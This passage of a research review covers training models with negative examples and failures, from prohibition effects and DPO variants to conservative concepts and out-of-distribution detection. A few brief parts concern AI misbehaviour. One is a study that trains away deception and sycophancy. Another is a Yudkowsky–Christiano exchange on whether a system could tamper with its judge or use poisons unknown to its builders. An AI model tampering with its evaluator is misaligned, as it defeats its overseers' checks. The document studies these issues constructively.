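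In 27.2% of the failures, the word was more likely with the prohibition than without it. This also happened in 12.8% of the successes, so naming the word raised its probability for about 16% of all prompts. The paper's subtitle, "Why Negative Constraints Backfire", fits only these cases. In another 40% of failures, the prohibition lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough to keep the word out. In the remaining failures, it had little effect.

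To find where the prohibition acted inside the network, Rana reran the prompts that included it, but replaced the activations after one layer, only at the position where the model was about to answer, with those from the same prompt without it. When the model had avoided the forbidden word, replacing activations in the last layers raised the word's probability by up to 0.38, so those layers had been suppressing it. When the model had used the word, replacing activations in the later layers lowered its probability by up to 0.15, so the prohibition had made those activations favour the word.

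This is the most direct evidence that a prohibition can activate what it forbids, but the test probably makes the problem look more common than it is. Rana chose equal numbers of prompts from each of the five pressure groups, so the highest group supplied only a fifth of the failures in this test, although it accounted for about 70% of all failures. The lowest group, where a failed prohibition typically raised the word's probability, counted as much toward the average as the highest.

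The first version of the paper made a stronger claim, attributing 87.5% of failures to priming, meaning that mentioning the word made the model more likely to use it. The evidence was that the model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "do not". Rana later found several errors, reran all the experiments and checked how common this attention pattern was when the model obeyed. It appeared in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes, so it can't explain the failures.

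Rana suggests forbidding a category instead ("do not mention any cities") or describing what the answer should contain, but hasn't tested either. Either approach might prevent failures caused by naming the forbidden word, though it would help less when that word is the most natural answer.

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 5,000 prompts of the form "do not mention X", followed by varying amounts of other text. It measured the probability of X without checking whether the models went on to write it. In most of the models, X was more likely soon after the prohibition than after the longest stretches of other text, and related text made this rebound stronger than repetition did. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound.

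Mann and colleagues compare this with people who can't stop thinking of a white bear after being told not to. But a language model may be more likely to use any word that has just appeared in its prompt, forbidden or not. Their main measure compares the same prohibition at different distances, so it can't separate the effect of "do not" from the effect of a recent mention. That would require a comparison with a prompt that mentions X without forbidding it.

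## What makes a labelled failure more informative?

A failure labelled only "wrong" doesn't show what went wrong or what the learner should do instead. Developers can supply some of that information by choosing failures more carefully, pointing to the faulty step, or changing how training uses the example.

### Choosing near misses

Hamdan and Yuret trace the interest in near misses to Patrick Winston, whose 1970 doctoral thesis at MIT described a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from structures of toy blocks. An arch has two upright blocks with a third lying across them. Suppose a teacher shows the program an arch, then the same blocks with the uprights pushed together, labelled "not an arch". Only one thing has changed, so the program can infer that the uprights must not touch. If the third block lies on the ground instead, the program can infer that the uprights must support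 it.

If a failure differs from a right example in d respects, any combination of them could be the reason for the label, which gives 2^d − 1 possible explanations. That is one explanation for one difference and 1,023 for ten. To produce a failure with only one difference, the teacher has to understand the concept well enough to change one thing at a time, and the program has to describe the blocks by relations such as "touches" and "supports". A network that learns from pixels or tokens may register many small differences where a person sees one.

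Hamdan and Yuret tested near misses on language models with a method called Likra, short for "likelihood ratio". They trained one copy of a model to write right answers to the ARC science questions and another to write wrong ones, such as "salt water". (In practice the copies share a base model and differ only in a small set of added weights.) Both copies learn by ordinary next-token training, so no step pushes an answer down. To answer a test question, Likra scores each option by

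score = log p₊(answer | question) − log p₋(answer | question)

where p₊ comes from the copy trained on right answers and p₋ from the copy trained on wrong ones. Suppose p₊ is 0.44 for "salt water" and 0.33 for "table salt", while p₋ is 0.60 and 0.15. The ratios are 0.73 and 2.2, so Likra picks table salt, although the copy trained on right answers preferred salt water.

The table gives accuracy on ARC and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text.

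| Model | Test | Base model | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ARC | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B | HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ARC | 63.7% | 64.1% | 80.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 84.6% | 83.6% | 95.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | ARC | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

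Much of the improvement came between 64 and 128 wrong answers. That increase takes only eight more gradient steps, but it raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on ARC by nearly 15 percentage points. Doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average. Accuracy rose in much the same way when Hamdan and Yuret used the untrained base model for p₊, so the right answers were hardly needed.

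They also compared wrong answers from three sources. Wrong options from the same question, such as "salt water" for the question about compounds, helped most. Wrong options from other ARC questions, such as "reduce the energy requirements", helped less, and text from HellaSwag, such as "is playing the piano", helped least. Even the HellaSwag text brought accuracy to about 70%, above the 66.3% from right answers alone.

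A few hundred wrong answers can't contain the science needed for the test, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that this knowledge was already in the base model. Training on right answers barely reduced the likelihood of plausible wrong ones. Training on wrong answers made right ones less likely, even though the copy trained this way saw no right answers during fine-tuning. Learning how test-writers phrase wrong options can't fully explain the improvement, because wrong options from other ARC questions had the same style and helped less.

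Likra can choose between given answers but can't easily write one. Hamdan and Yuret attribute this to its use of two models. A likely difficulty is that nonsense can have a high ratio. A garbled string with a probability of 10⁻⁹ under p₊ and 10⁻¹² under p₋ has a ratio of 1,000, far above the 2.2 for table salt. A multiple-choice test avoids the problem because its writers have excluded garbled strings. Hamdan and Yuret therefore suggest using Likra to check answers that another model has written.

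A developer could train a generator with DPO, using near misses as the rejected answers. But lowering the probability of a near miss can also lower that of the right answer it resembles, a risk that Likra avoids. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) tried this approach with mathematics problems. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning with the usual reward reversed, so that wrong answers with convincing reasoning received the highest reward. A reward model and a language-model judge assessed the reasoning, and a format check kept the model from getting credit for a wrong answer by leaving the answer out. In one example, the reward model scored a plausible wrong solution at 3.34 and a correct one at 3.21.

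Di and colleagues paired these failures with correct answers from the model they wanted to improve, which had already been through ordinary reinforcement learning. For comparison, they also ran DPO with the model's own wrong answers. The averages printed in the paper are too low because they divide the sum of seven test scores by eight. Dividing by seven gives these figures:

| Model | Reinforcement learning only | Then DPO with its own wrong answers | Then DPO with plausible wrong answers |
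|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Plausible failures were the only kind that improved all three models, but only by 0.3 to 0.6 points. The abstract reports an average improvement of 2.03%, which doesn't match these scores even as a relative change. The larger Qwen model gained the most on ARC (from 85.7% to 90.4%) but got worse on three of the seven tests. The results are better evidence that poorly chosen failures do harm than that plausible ones help much.

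The label also has to be right. When Di and colleagues applied DPO directly to the original 7-billion-weight model, its average on five mathematics tests fell from 33.3 to 27.0 if they didn't require the answers labelled as failures to be wrong, and rose to 34.5 if they did.

### Modelling the failures

If a model never produces a right answer, it has nothing to pair its failures with. Lee, Amos and Fanti (2025), in *BaNEL*, looked for a way to learn in this situation, on the assumption that checking an attempt is expensive, as in a clinical trial. Their method, Bayesian Negative Evidence Learning, trains a second model to recognise what the failures have in common:

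1. The generator writes a batch of outputs, and a checker finds that all of them fail.
2. A separate "failure model" trains on this batch for many passes, until it assigns high probability to similar outputs.
3. The generator writes a larger set of candidates. For each candidate x, the algorithm calculates p_generator(x) / p_failure(x). A low ratio means that x resembles the known failures.
4. The algorithm keeps the candidates with the highest ratios and sends only these to the checker.
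5. If they all fail too, the generator trains on them, which makes outputs of that kind more likely. A new failure model also trains on them, and the process returns to step 3.

No step directly lowers the probability of a failure, and Lee and colleagues expect this to preserve more of what the generator learned in pretraining. The generator trains on the failed outputs that are least like earlier failures.

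How much the filter helps depends on what it discards. If the generator's success rate is ρ, and the filter discards a share q of all outputs and a share s of the successful ones, the new success rate is

ρ_new = ρ (1 − s) / (1 − q)

The failure model can make many mistakes and still be useful as a filter. Suppose the success rate ρ is 0.0004 and the filter discards 90% of outputs. If it discards no successes, the success rate among the remaining outputs rises tenfold to 0.004. If it discards half of the successes, the rate still rises fivefold. If it discards 90% of them, the rate doesn't change, and the filter is no better than chance.

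In the main test with a usable success rate, the generator wrote addition questions, and an attempt succeeded if a small language model answered wrongly. The generator started with a success rate of about 0.0004 and could use the checker at most 7,500 times. It would have found about three successes by luck in that many attempts, so Lee and colleagues removed any successes from the training data.

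The success rate rose to an average of 11.1% over five runs, 278 times the starting rate. The median was 4.9%, about 122 times the starting rate, so a few good runs raised the average. Two older methods, which reward a generator for producing something new, improved the rate by factors of 2.1 and 1.45.

The search reduced thousands of failed attempts to two rules that a person could state. Some of the successful questions included numbers with leading zeros, such as 006509, which were absent from the generator's pretraining data. Others required carrying a digit through a long sum, such as 99999999 + 9. Lee and colleagues wrote a short program to produce questions of each kind, and more than 99% of them fooled the small model.

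The 278-fold figure comes from the best point in training. The success rate then fell, and Lee and colleagues suggest this is partly because the generator begins to write outputs close to the right ones. The failure model then trains on these near misses and starts to reject successes too. To find the peak, the researchers measured success on 60,000 outputs, eight times the number of checks allowed in training. A developer who had never seen a success couldn't do this. In actual use, however, the algorithm stops at the first success, which ordinary reinforcement learning can then reinforce.

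In a test with handwritten digits, BaNEL made a generator trained on 0s about 13,500 times as likely to produce one of a set of 6s, but the probability only rose from 8 × 10⁻²⁶ to about 10⁻²¹. For a test on mathematics, Lee and colleagues chose six school-level problems that a small Qwen model solved in between 0.01% and 0.3% of attempts. BaNEL had a higher success rate than the stronger of the two older methods on four problems and a lower rate on one. On the remaining problem, it had about the same success rate with a sixth as many checks.

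BaNEL uses a lot of computing power to reduce the number of checks. On the digits task, it did worse than the stronger of the older methods when the failure model trained for fewer than ten passes. Keeping a second model also takes substantial computing resources if the generator is large. Lee and colleagues tried using the generator itself as the failure model, with a prompt that requested an incorrect answer, but this training also changed the generator's ordinary behaviour.

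### Locating the error

Penalizing a whole solution also penalizes its correct steps. In one problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. A model might correctly decide to convert the minutes to hours, wrongly multiply 50 by 60 instead of dividing, then correctly multiply the result by 12 and answer $36,000.

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, locate the mistake without asking a person to mark each step. They have the model continue the solution several times from a given step and count how many continuations reach the right answer. This gives each step an advantage:

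advantage of a step = chance of a right answer after it − chance before it

Suppose the model solves Weng's problem 80% of the time after stating the plan, and never after multiplying 50 by 60. The wrong multiplication then has an advantage of −0.8, while the multiplication by 12 has an advantage of zero because the chance of success was already zero.

Setlur and colleagues cut a failed solution off at the "first pit", the step after which continuations lead to wrong answers. They then use it as the rejected answer in DPO, paired with a correct solution. They prove that training on suitably constructed pairs of this kind is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by its advantage.

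They tested this on GSM8K and the harder MATH, with training problems that GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote. When they used whole failed solutions in DPO, adding more problems hardly improved the results. After they cut the solutions at the first pit, performance kept improving with more problems and matched what they would have expected from eight times as many positive examples.

Setlur and colleagues found that when models were trained on positive examples, the error rate fell roughly in proportion to D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the number of examples. By those trends, eight times as much data reduces errors by only about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. But good examples are expensive, and the failures cost little because the model produces them itself.

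Locating errors also helps with a weakness of positive examples. A solution can reach the right answer despite an irrelevant or mistaken step, and a model trained on it learns that step too. Setlur and colleagues found that training a model on more of its own correct solutions to the same problems could leave performance flat or make it worse. Training on failures labelled step by step helped the model unlearn the irrelevant and mistaken steps.

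The method requires many extra continuations and a known final answer for every problem. It also measures what this particular model can recover from. If a step is correct but leads to a calculation that the model can't finish, every continuation fails and the step counts as a pit.

Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, tried to find faulty tokens without any answers at all. The model solves a problem, then writes an instruction that would make it reason badly about that problem, for example by acting as a careless reasoner. A frozen copy of the starting model then calculates the probability of each token in the solution, both with and without the instruction. The weight of the penalty on a token is

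G = max(0, p_with instruction − p_without instruction)

If the instruction raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, G is 0.3. If it lowers the probability or leaves it unchanged, G is zero and the token receives no penalty. Ordinary words should mostly avoid the penalty because they are about equally likely in good and bad reasoning.

Pei and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on MATH problems and tested them on seven sets of mathematics questions. Average accuracy rose by 2.3 points for the 1.7-billion-weight model, 7.5 for the 4-billion-weight model and 6.0 for the 8-billion-weight model. On AIME 2024, the 4-billion-weight model improved from 23.8% to 35.8%. The trained model also used words that signal reconsideration, such as "Wait", about twice as often as before.

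It is much less certain that the weights pick out mistakes. When Pei and colleagues replaced the instruction with irrelevant Wikipedia articles, training worked almost as well, yet there is no obvious reason why text about an unrelated subject would make reasoning errors in particular more likely. They also found that "style" tokens, which they regard as noise, received on average 3.4 times as much weight as tokens that matter for the task. That was better than the ratio of 5.4 for a method that imitates a teacher with access to the answer, but the weights were still far from isolating the errors.

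The penalty may instead help by making the model less hasty. The main results come from Qwen3 with its "thinking" mode turned off, and a model that reconsiders its steps more often may be recovering some of what that mode provides. The paper reports that the method also beat its rivals with thinking turned on, so this may not account for the whole gain. Under either explanation, the method trains the model against tokens that nobody has checked, so its success is weak evidence about the value of accurate labels.

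### Marking failures in the training text

Developers can also keep failures in the training text and mark them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *Learning From Failure* for agents, language models that use tools such as a calculator or a search engine. GPT-3.5 attempted each training problem three times. The researchers then added a request to each problem for a solution that "correctly" answers the question if GPT-3.5 had solved it, or "incorrectly" answers it if GPT-3.5 had failed. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models on both the successes and the failures by ordinary next-token training. At test time they always asked for a correct solution.

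The last step makes this method different from warnings that backfire, because the model learns a separate pattern for each request and the developer uses only the good one.

The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests. The models in the last two columns also trained on 10,000 failures.

| Model | Right solutions | Right solutions only | Unmarked failures added | Marked failures added |
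|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,000 | 55.9% | 63.4% | 64.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5,000 | 64.2% | 65.0% | 67.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2,000 | 65.2% | 66.5% | 67.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5,000 | 70.8% | 69.1% | 71.3% |

Marked failures helped in every case, and helped most when correct solutions were scarce. The mark itself added between 1.2 and 2.5 points. In the top row, unmarked failures account for 7.5 of the 8.7 points gained. The model apparently learned from the good parts of failed solutions, much as it would from positive examples. As Wang and colleagues added more failures, the trained model became better at predicting correct solutions it hadn't seen.

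The wording of the mark made almost no difference. Average accuracy was 63.6% with "correct" and "incorrect", 63.3% with the two words swapped, and 64.0% with two random strings. The mark sorts the examples into groups, whatever its literal meaning.

The failures have to be fairly good because the model learns from their content. With 2,000 correct solutions, replacing GPT-3.5's failures with those of a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B lowered accuracy from 64.6% to 52.7%, below the 55.9% from correct solutions alone. Di and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on unmarked failures after reinforcement learning lowered the average for all three of their models.

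Labelling failures in more detail can help a little. Wang and colleagues tried this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. They grouped the failures by how much the answer overlapped with the right one and gave each group its own label. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 28.8% to 29.8% for the smaller model and from 28.4% to 29.6% for the larger.

A model can still pick up bad behaviour from failures that are marked as failures. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-weight model trained only on right solutions used its tools incorrectly 3.6% of the time. Adding unmarked failures raised this to 10.5%. Adding marked failures raised it to 7.9%, even though the model was asked for correct solutions. The model trained with marked failures was still more accurate overall, because its reasoning improved by more than its tool use declined, but that trade would be a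 bad one if the failure were dangerous. The method also teaches the model to produce failures on request, so anyone who knows the mark can ask for them.

### Bounding the loss

The methods so far add information to the example. Limiting the penalty adds none, but it can stop training from continuing to push after the label has done its work, which damages other outputs. Negative Self-Distillation does this by passing the unlikelihood loss through the sigmoid function σ. The penalty on a token with probability p becomes

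L = G · σ(−log(1 − p)) = G / (2 − p)

Without the weight G, this lies between one half and one, so it has the upper limit that the unlikelihood loss lacks. The difference is larger in the pull on the token's logit, which is p(1 − p)/(2 − p)² for the new penalty. Leaving out G again, the three kinds of penalty compare as follows:

| Probability of the token | Plain negative gradient | Unlikelihood | Bounded unlikelihood |
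|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The bounded penalty hardly affects tokens that the model almost never or almost always writes, and has the strongest effect on tokens with a probability of two-thirds. Common phrases are therefore fairly safe from it.

Pushes can add up without limit even if each one is bounded. Pei and colleagues also used a small term that discourages the model from drifting from its starting point. When they removed it, training became unstable and broke down at about step 120, although the penalty was still bounded.

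Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a loss for making a model unlearn unwanted text, sets its limit by comparison with the starting model. It is DPO without the preferred answer. For an unwanted answer with probability p now and p_ref in the starting model, the loss is

L = (2/β) log(1 + (p/p_ref)^β)

Its gradient is the plain negative gradient multiplied by

w = 2(p/p_ref)^β / (1 + (p/p_ref)^β)

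At the start p equals p_ref, so w is 1 and the step is the same as without the limit. As the answer becomes less likely, w falls towards zero and the loss approaches its minimum of zero. The constant β determines how soon this happens. Once the answer is 100 times less likely than at the start, w is 0.02 if β is 1, but still 0.77 if β is 0.1. If β is 0.1, w is still 0.4 when the answer is a million times less likely.

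In this formula, w depends on how far an answer's probability has fallen, not on how low it is, so an answer that was already very unlikely in the starting model gets the full push at first. A dataset of such answers can therefore still cause squeezing early in NPO training.

### Using failures to compare training methods

A developer can also collect failures into a test and search for training that reduces them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a team from the Anthropic Fellows Program had AI systems propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, while largely preserving the model's general abilities. Public benchmarks measured each kind of failure. The failure rate only indicated whether a method worked, so the systems had to find out what to teach the model instead.

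The best methods significantly reduced the failures, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark that the systems hadn't optimised for, to audits in longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. They also did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the researchers had to propose a method in one attempt, so the comparison partly reflects the advantage of testing many methods. Such a search also needs a reliable test for the failure, so it can't start on a failure that nobody has described.

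## Can a learner be kept to acceptable outputs by good examples alone?

Every method so far needs somebody to find failures. Yudkowsky's conservative concept starts from the good examples instead. The learner accepts only things that closely resemble them, in the hope that this will exclude poisons nobody thought of.

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an article from a website that published explanations of ideas in AI alignment, illustrates this with numbers. A learner asks about seven numbers. The answer is "yes" for 3, 5, 13 and 19, and "no" for 4, 14 and 28. The article lists four rules that fit all seven answers:

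| Rule | Numbers from 1 to 100 it admits | Admits 7? | Admits 9? | Admits 21? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all odd numbers | 50 | yes | yes | yes |
| odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | yes | yes | no |
| primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | yes | no | no |
| only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | no | no | no |

"All odd numbers" is the simplest rule, but it also accepts −1 and 9^999, which have little in common with 3 or 19 apart from being odd. A rule that accepts only the four examples is the narrowest, but it rejects every new number. A conservative concept is a compromise, such as the odd numbers from 3 to 19 or the primes in that range. The article gives no formula for how much extra complexity to accept in exchange for a narrower rule.

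Good examples alone can be strong evidence for a limit. If a teacher picked four odd numbers below 100 at random, the chance that all four would lie between 3 and 19 is (9/50)⁴, or about one in 950. A learner who sees four such numbers therefore has good reason to suspect an upper limit. If all four are also prime, that is much weaker evidence that only primes are acceptable, because four random picks from the odd numbers between 3 and 19 would all be prime 37% of the time. Labeling 9 as acceptable or unacceptable would settle whether the rule excludes odd numbers in that range that aren't prime.

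Taylor and colleagues describe the same problem with screwdrivers. A system sees 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then has to make a screwdriver. If it learns the simplest rule, it may make an extremely tiny one, because that is cheaper to make. If it learns the narrowest rule, it may report that it can't make any, because it can't copy a training example exactly. Taylor and colleagues want it to make a fairly average screwdriver, but they don't know what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, or whether "conservative" describes a single natural kind of rule.

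### Is this just a heavy penalty on false positives?

A commenter on the Arbital article asked whether a conservative concept was simply the result of training a classifier to avoid false positives, the bad cases that it accepts. Another comment wrote the idea as a loss:

L = 100(1 − λ)·(false positive rate) + (1 − λ)·(false negative rate) + λ·(complexity)

One reply was that every classifier is supposed to avoid false positives, so the description doesn't explain how to do it. The training data may be ambiguous in ways the trainer doesn't know about, and then the learner can't work out what the trainer meant.

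The number example supports this reply. All four rules get all seven answers right, so both error rates are zero on the training data, and multiplying zero by 100 changes nothing. Only the complexity term is left, and it favours "all odd numbers". For a conservative concept, the loss must also charge a rule for the unlabelled cases it admits:

L = (error rate) + λ·(complexity) + μ·(share of possible inputs admitted)

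Among the numbers from 1 to 100, that share is 0.50 for all odd numbers and 0.09 for the odd numbers from 3 to 19. For burritos, somebody has to decide which possible objects to count and how much weight to give each one. The extra term therefore adds an assumption about negative examples, that an arbitrary object is probably not an acceptable burrito.

### Searching inside the boundary

A narrow concept can still admit something bad, and a strong search may find it. Suppose the right rule is "primes from 3 to 19", but the learner has learned "odd numbers from 3 to 19", which wrongly admits 9 and 15. A system that picks an admitted number at random makes a mistake two times in nine, while one that looks for the admitted number with the most divisors picks 15 every time.

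Arbital itself raises the objection that if developers rely on conservatism to restrain a powerful optimiser, the definition of "conservative" must have no loopholes. The article suggests that the system should be cautious about its plan as well as its product. To make a burrito, it would buy ingredients and cook them, as people do, instead of using nanomachines, and it would flag any unusual step for a person to check. The article also considers a definition that automatically rejects any option that is the only one with some special property the search is looking for. But every planned event is special in at least one way, because the system planned it.

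A developer can also limit the search. Taylor and colleagues discuss a "quantiliser", which ranks possible actions by their chance of success and picks one at random from, say, the top 1%. If one in a million ordinary actions is dangerous, then at most one in 10,000 of the top 1% can be, even if the ranking puts every dangerous action at the top. It is hard to find a starting set of actions that is safe on average and whose top 1% can still do the job.

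### Generalising a concept or predicting a judge

Christiano (2016), another alignment researcher, suggested keeping a range of hypotheses about what "burrito" means. The system would then make whatever is most likely to be a burrito, which may differ from the most burrito-like thing. If the four number rules were equally likely, 7 would be a safer new number than 9, because 7 satisfies three of the rules and 9 satisfies two.

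Yudkowsky doubted that this would be enough. If the bad examples were stale burritos and the good ones fresh, the system might remove every trace of staleness and produce something further from "stale" than any real burrito. It might also find a strange object whose appearance made its model of human judgement completely certain. He allowed that Christiano's method might be a form of conservatism if it had enough hypotheses.

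In another comment three days later, Christiano distinguished two things a trainer might expect of the system. The first is to generalise the concept "burrito" from examples to new cases as intended, which he felt hopeless about. The second is to predict the verdict of a judging process that the trainer can run. The trainer then rewards the system for burritos that pass. If the system can learn what is "definitely a burrito", it can earn the reward by making only those, so nobody has to build in conservatism separately.

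Yudkowsky replied that generalising cautiously from a few burritos seemed much easier than building a judge that could detect every poison. He also asked whether the system could tamper with the judge or use a poison unknown to its builders. Christiano answered that much depends on how powerful the judge has to be. If it examines only 1% of burritos, it can use 50 times as many resources on each one as the producer does and still use half as many overall. He thought a judge modestly more powerful than the producer would probably be enough, but said the biggest open problem in his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

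Checking 1% of burritos may be enough to train the producer, but it won't stop a poisoned burrito among the other 99%. In Christiano's second case, the learner also gets bad examples, because each rejection by the judge is a labelled failure.

### Density models and house numbers

Density models test most directly whether a learner can recognise unfamiliar inputs from good examples. A density model learns which inputs are common in its training data and gives each new input a density, p(x), which roughly measures how common very similar inputs are. Nguyen and colleagues suggested in 2014 that fooling images might have a low p(x), in which case a system could discount the classifier's confidence in them.

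In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested whether density models could recognise unfamiliar images. They trained Glow, a model that can calculate densities exactly, on one set of images and measured the density it gave to another. The table shows the results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density.

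| Training images | New images of the same kind | Images of another kind |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A model trained on pictures of animals and vehicles gave pictures of house numbers a higher density than new pictures of animals and vehicles. The average gap was 1.075 bits per value, or about 3,300 bits for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. A rule that rejected low-density images would reject the animals and vehicles before the house numbers.

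Two other types of density model failed in the same way. Glow also gave house numbers a higher density than its training data when Nalisnick and colleagues trained it on celebrity faces or ImageNet photographs. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density than house numbers. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference.

The researchers explained the result with an approximation. If two sets of images have the same average, and the model's log-density has curvature h around it, then in one dimension

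average log-density of new set − average log-density of training set ≈ ½·h·(v_new − v_training)

where v is the variance. Near a peak, h is negative, so a set with less variance gets a higher density. House numbers have roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. Moving pixels towards mid-grey raised the density of both kinds of image, and images of a single colour had the highest density of all.

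The density can also be highest where samples almost never occur. If 3,072 independent numbers are each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the density is highest when all of them are zero, but nearly every sample is about 55 units from that point. A perfectly grey image can therefore have a very high density even if the training data contain nothing like it.

Nalisnick and colleagues didn't use evolved fooling images, so they didn't test Nguyen's suggestion directly. But an adversary could select images for density as well as confidence, and their result for single-colour images suggests that simple patterns might score high on both.

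### Repairs since 2018

*WAIC, but Why?* (2018), by Choi and Jang, independently found the same failure and proposed combining several density models, with a penalty when their densities differ. Other researchers have compared an image's density under two models. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites work that attributes the failure to simple background statistics, which unfamiliar images can share with the training data.

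Researchers are still working on the original failure in 2026. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) starts from the CIFAR-10 and house-number result and argues that increasing the entropy, or randomness, of unfamiliar inputs can make density a better guide. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) also treats density as unreliable. Its method takes a model that turns random noise into images, uses it to map an image back to noise, and tests whether that noise looks like an ordinary random sample.

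Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a density model on an image classifier's internal representations to test whether pixels were the problem. But such representations can leave out the relevant difference. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise only aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its representations to detect dogs. A standard distance measure scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance, because the training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats.

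Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect density model doesn't answer the right question. To decide whether an input is unfamiliar, a detector needs the ratio

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

An ideal detector compares the density of unfamiliar inputs with the density of good ones as a ratio, and good examples provide only the denominator. Järve and colleagues prove that the density of good inputs alone gives the best possible detector if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the whole space, because the numerator is then constant. Images of house numbers are not spread evenly, and many of them fall where a model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns high density.

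Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar data from a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar data from one centred on 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar data rates −3 and 3 as equally strange, although 3 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. It ranks a random unfamiliar point as stranger than a random familiar one about 86% of the time. A detector that rates larger numbers as stranger gets this ranking right 92% of the time, but choosing that detector requires knowing which side the unfamiliar data lie on.

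The same conflict appeared with real data. When Li and colleagues deliberately made a density model of ImageNet representations less accurate, it became better at detecting unfamiliar images. A modern image generator, the Diffusion Transformer, also failed their tests. Methods have improved since 2018, but no general fix exists. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* cites proofs that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs without restrictive assumptions about those inputs.

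### Which negatives are still needed

A few negative examples can give the detector some idea of the numerator, but only if they resemble the failures it will have to detect. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly classified bottles and cans as "anything else", but it had trouble with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. The most useful negatives would have been other small animals, which are close to the boundary the network had to learn.

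Some distinctions also don't appear in the learner's data. In Arbital's example, a safe burrito and a poisoned one can produce identical images. A tight boundary around images would admit both, so the learner has to draw its boundary around the objects that caused the images. Laboratory tests that label some burritos as poisoned would give it evidence that ingredients matter as well as appearance.

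### The cost of caution

If the intended rule is "all odd numbers", a learner that accepts odd numbers only up to 19 wrongly rejects every larger one. Kalavasis and colleagues found this narrow coverage in generators trained only on positive examples. More good examples can widen the range of outputs the learner accepts, but it still rejects any kind of good output its teacher hasn't shown it.

A stricter standard may make the task impossible. Taylor and colleagues consider training one system to make screwdrivers and another to distinguish them from the training examples. If the first system doesn't have the exact shade of paint used on the examples, the second can reject every screwdriver the first makes, however well it works as a tool.

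Training a system to be cautious can also make it worse at its ordinary work. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure about outliers, as Hendrycks and colleagues had done. This made it better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar object, but reduced its accuracy on altered images of familiar objects by more than 10%. A hospital that buys a new scanner would usually want its classifier to keep working on the new images rather than reject them as unfamiliar.

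### When to abstain or ask

Instead of accepting or rejecting a doubtful case, a learner can abstain. That is worthwhile when the expected cost of a mistake is higher than the cost of abstaining:

P(mistake) × (cost of a mistake) > (cost of abstaining)

If serving a poisoned burrito is 10,000 times as bad as checking with a person, the system should check whenever the chance of poison is above one in 10,000. This rule is only as good as the system's estimate of that chance. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with standard measures of uncertainty, setting the threshold so that each model accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, the models also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images. They tended to assign high uncertainty to familiar photographs that showed several objects and so had more than one reasonable label.

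Conformal prediction, which Taylor and colleagues discuss, gives a set of possible labels instead of just one. Under certain assumptions, the set contains the right label about 95% of the time. A system could answer when the set has one label and ask when it has several. But the other 5% may include the dangerous cases, and the guarantee can fail if inputs change in response to the system, for instance if an army starts to disguise its tanks.

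As with the members of an ensemble, the best question divides the remaining rules evenly. In the number example, a question about 9 eliminates two of the four rules whatever the answer. If 9 is wrong, only the primes and the list of four remain, and a question about 7 decides between them. A question about 21 would separate "all odd numbers" from the other three, so a "no" would still leave three rules.

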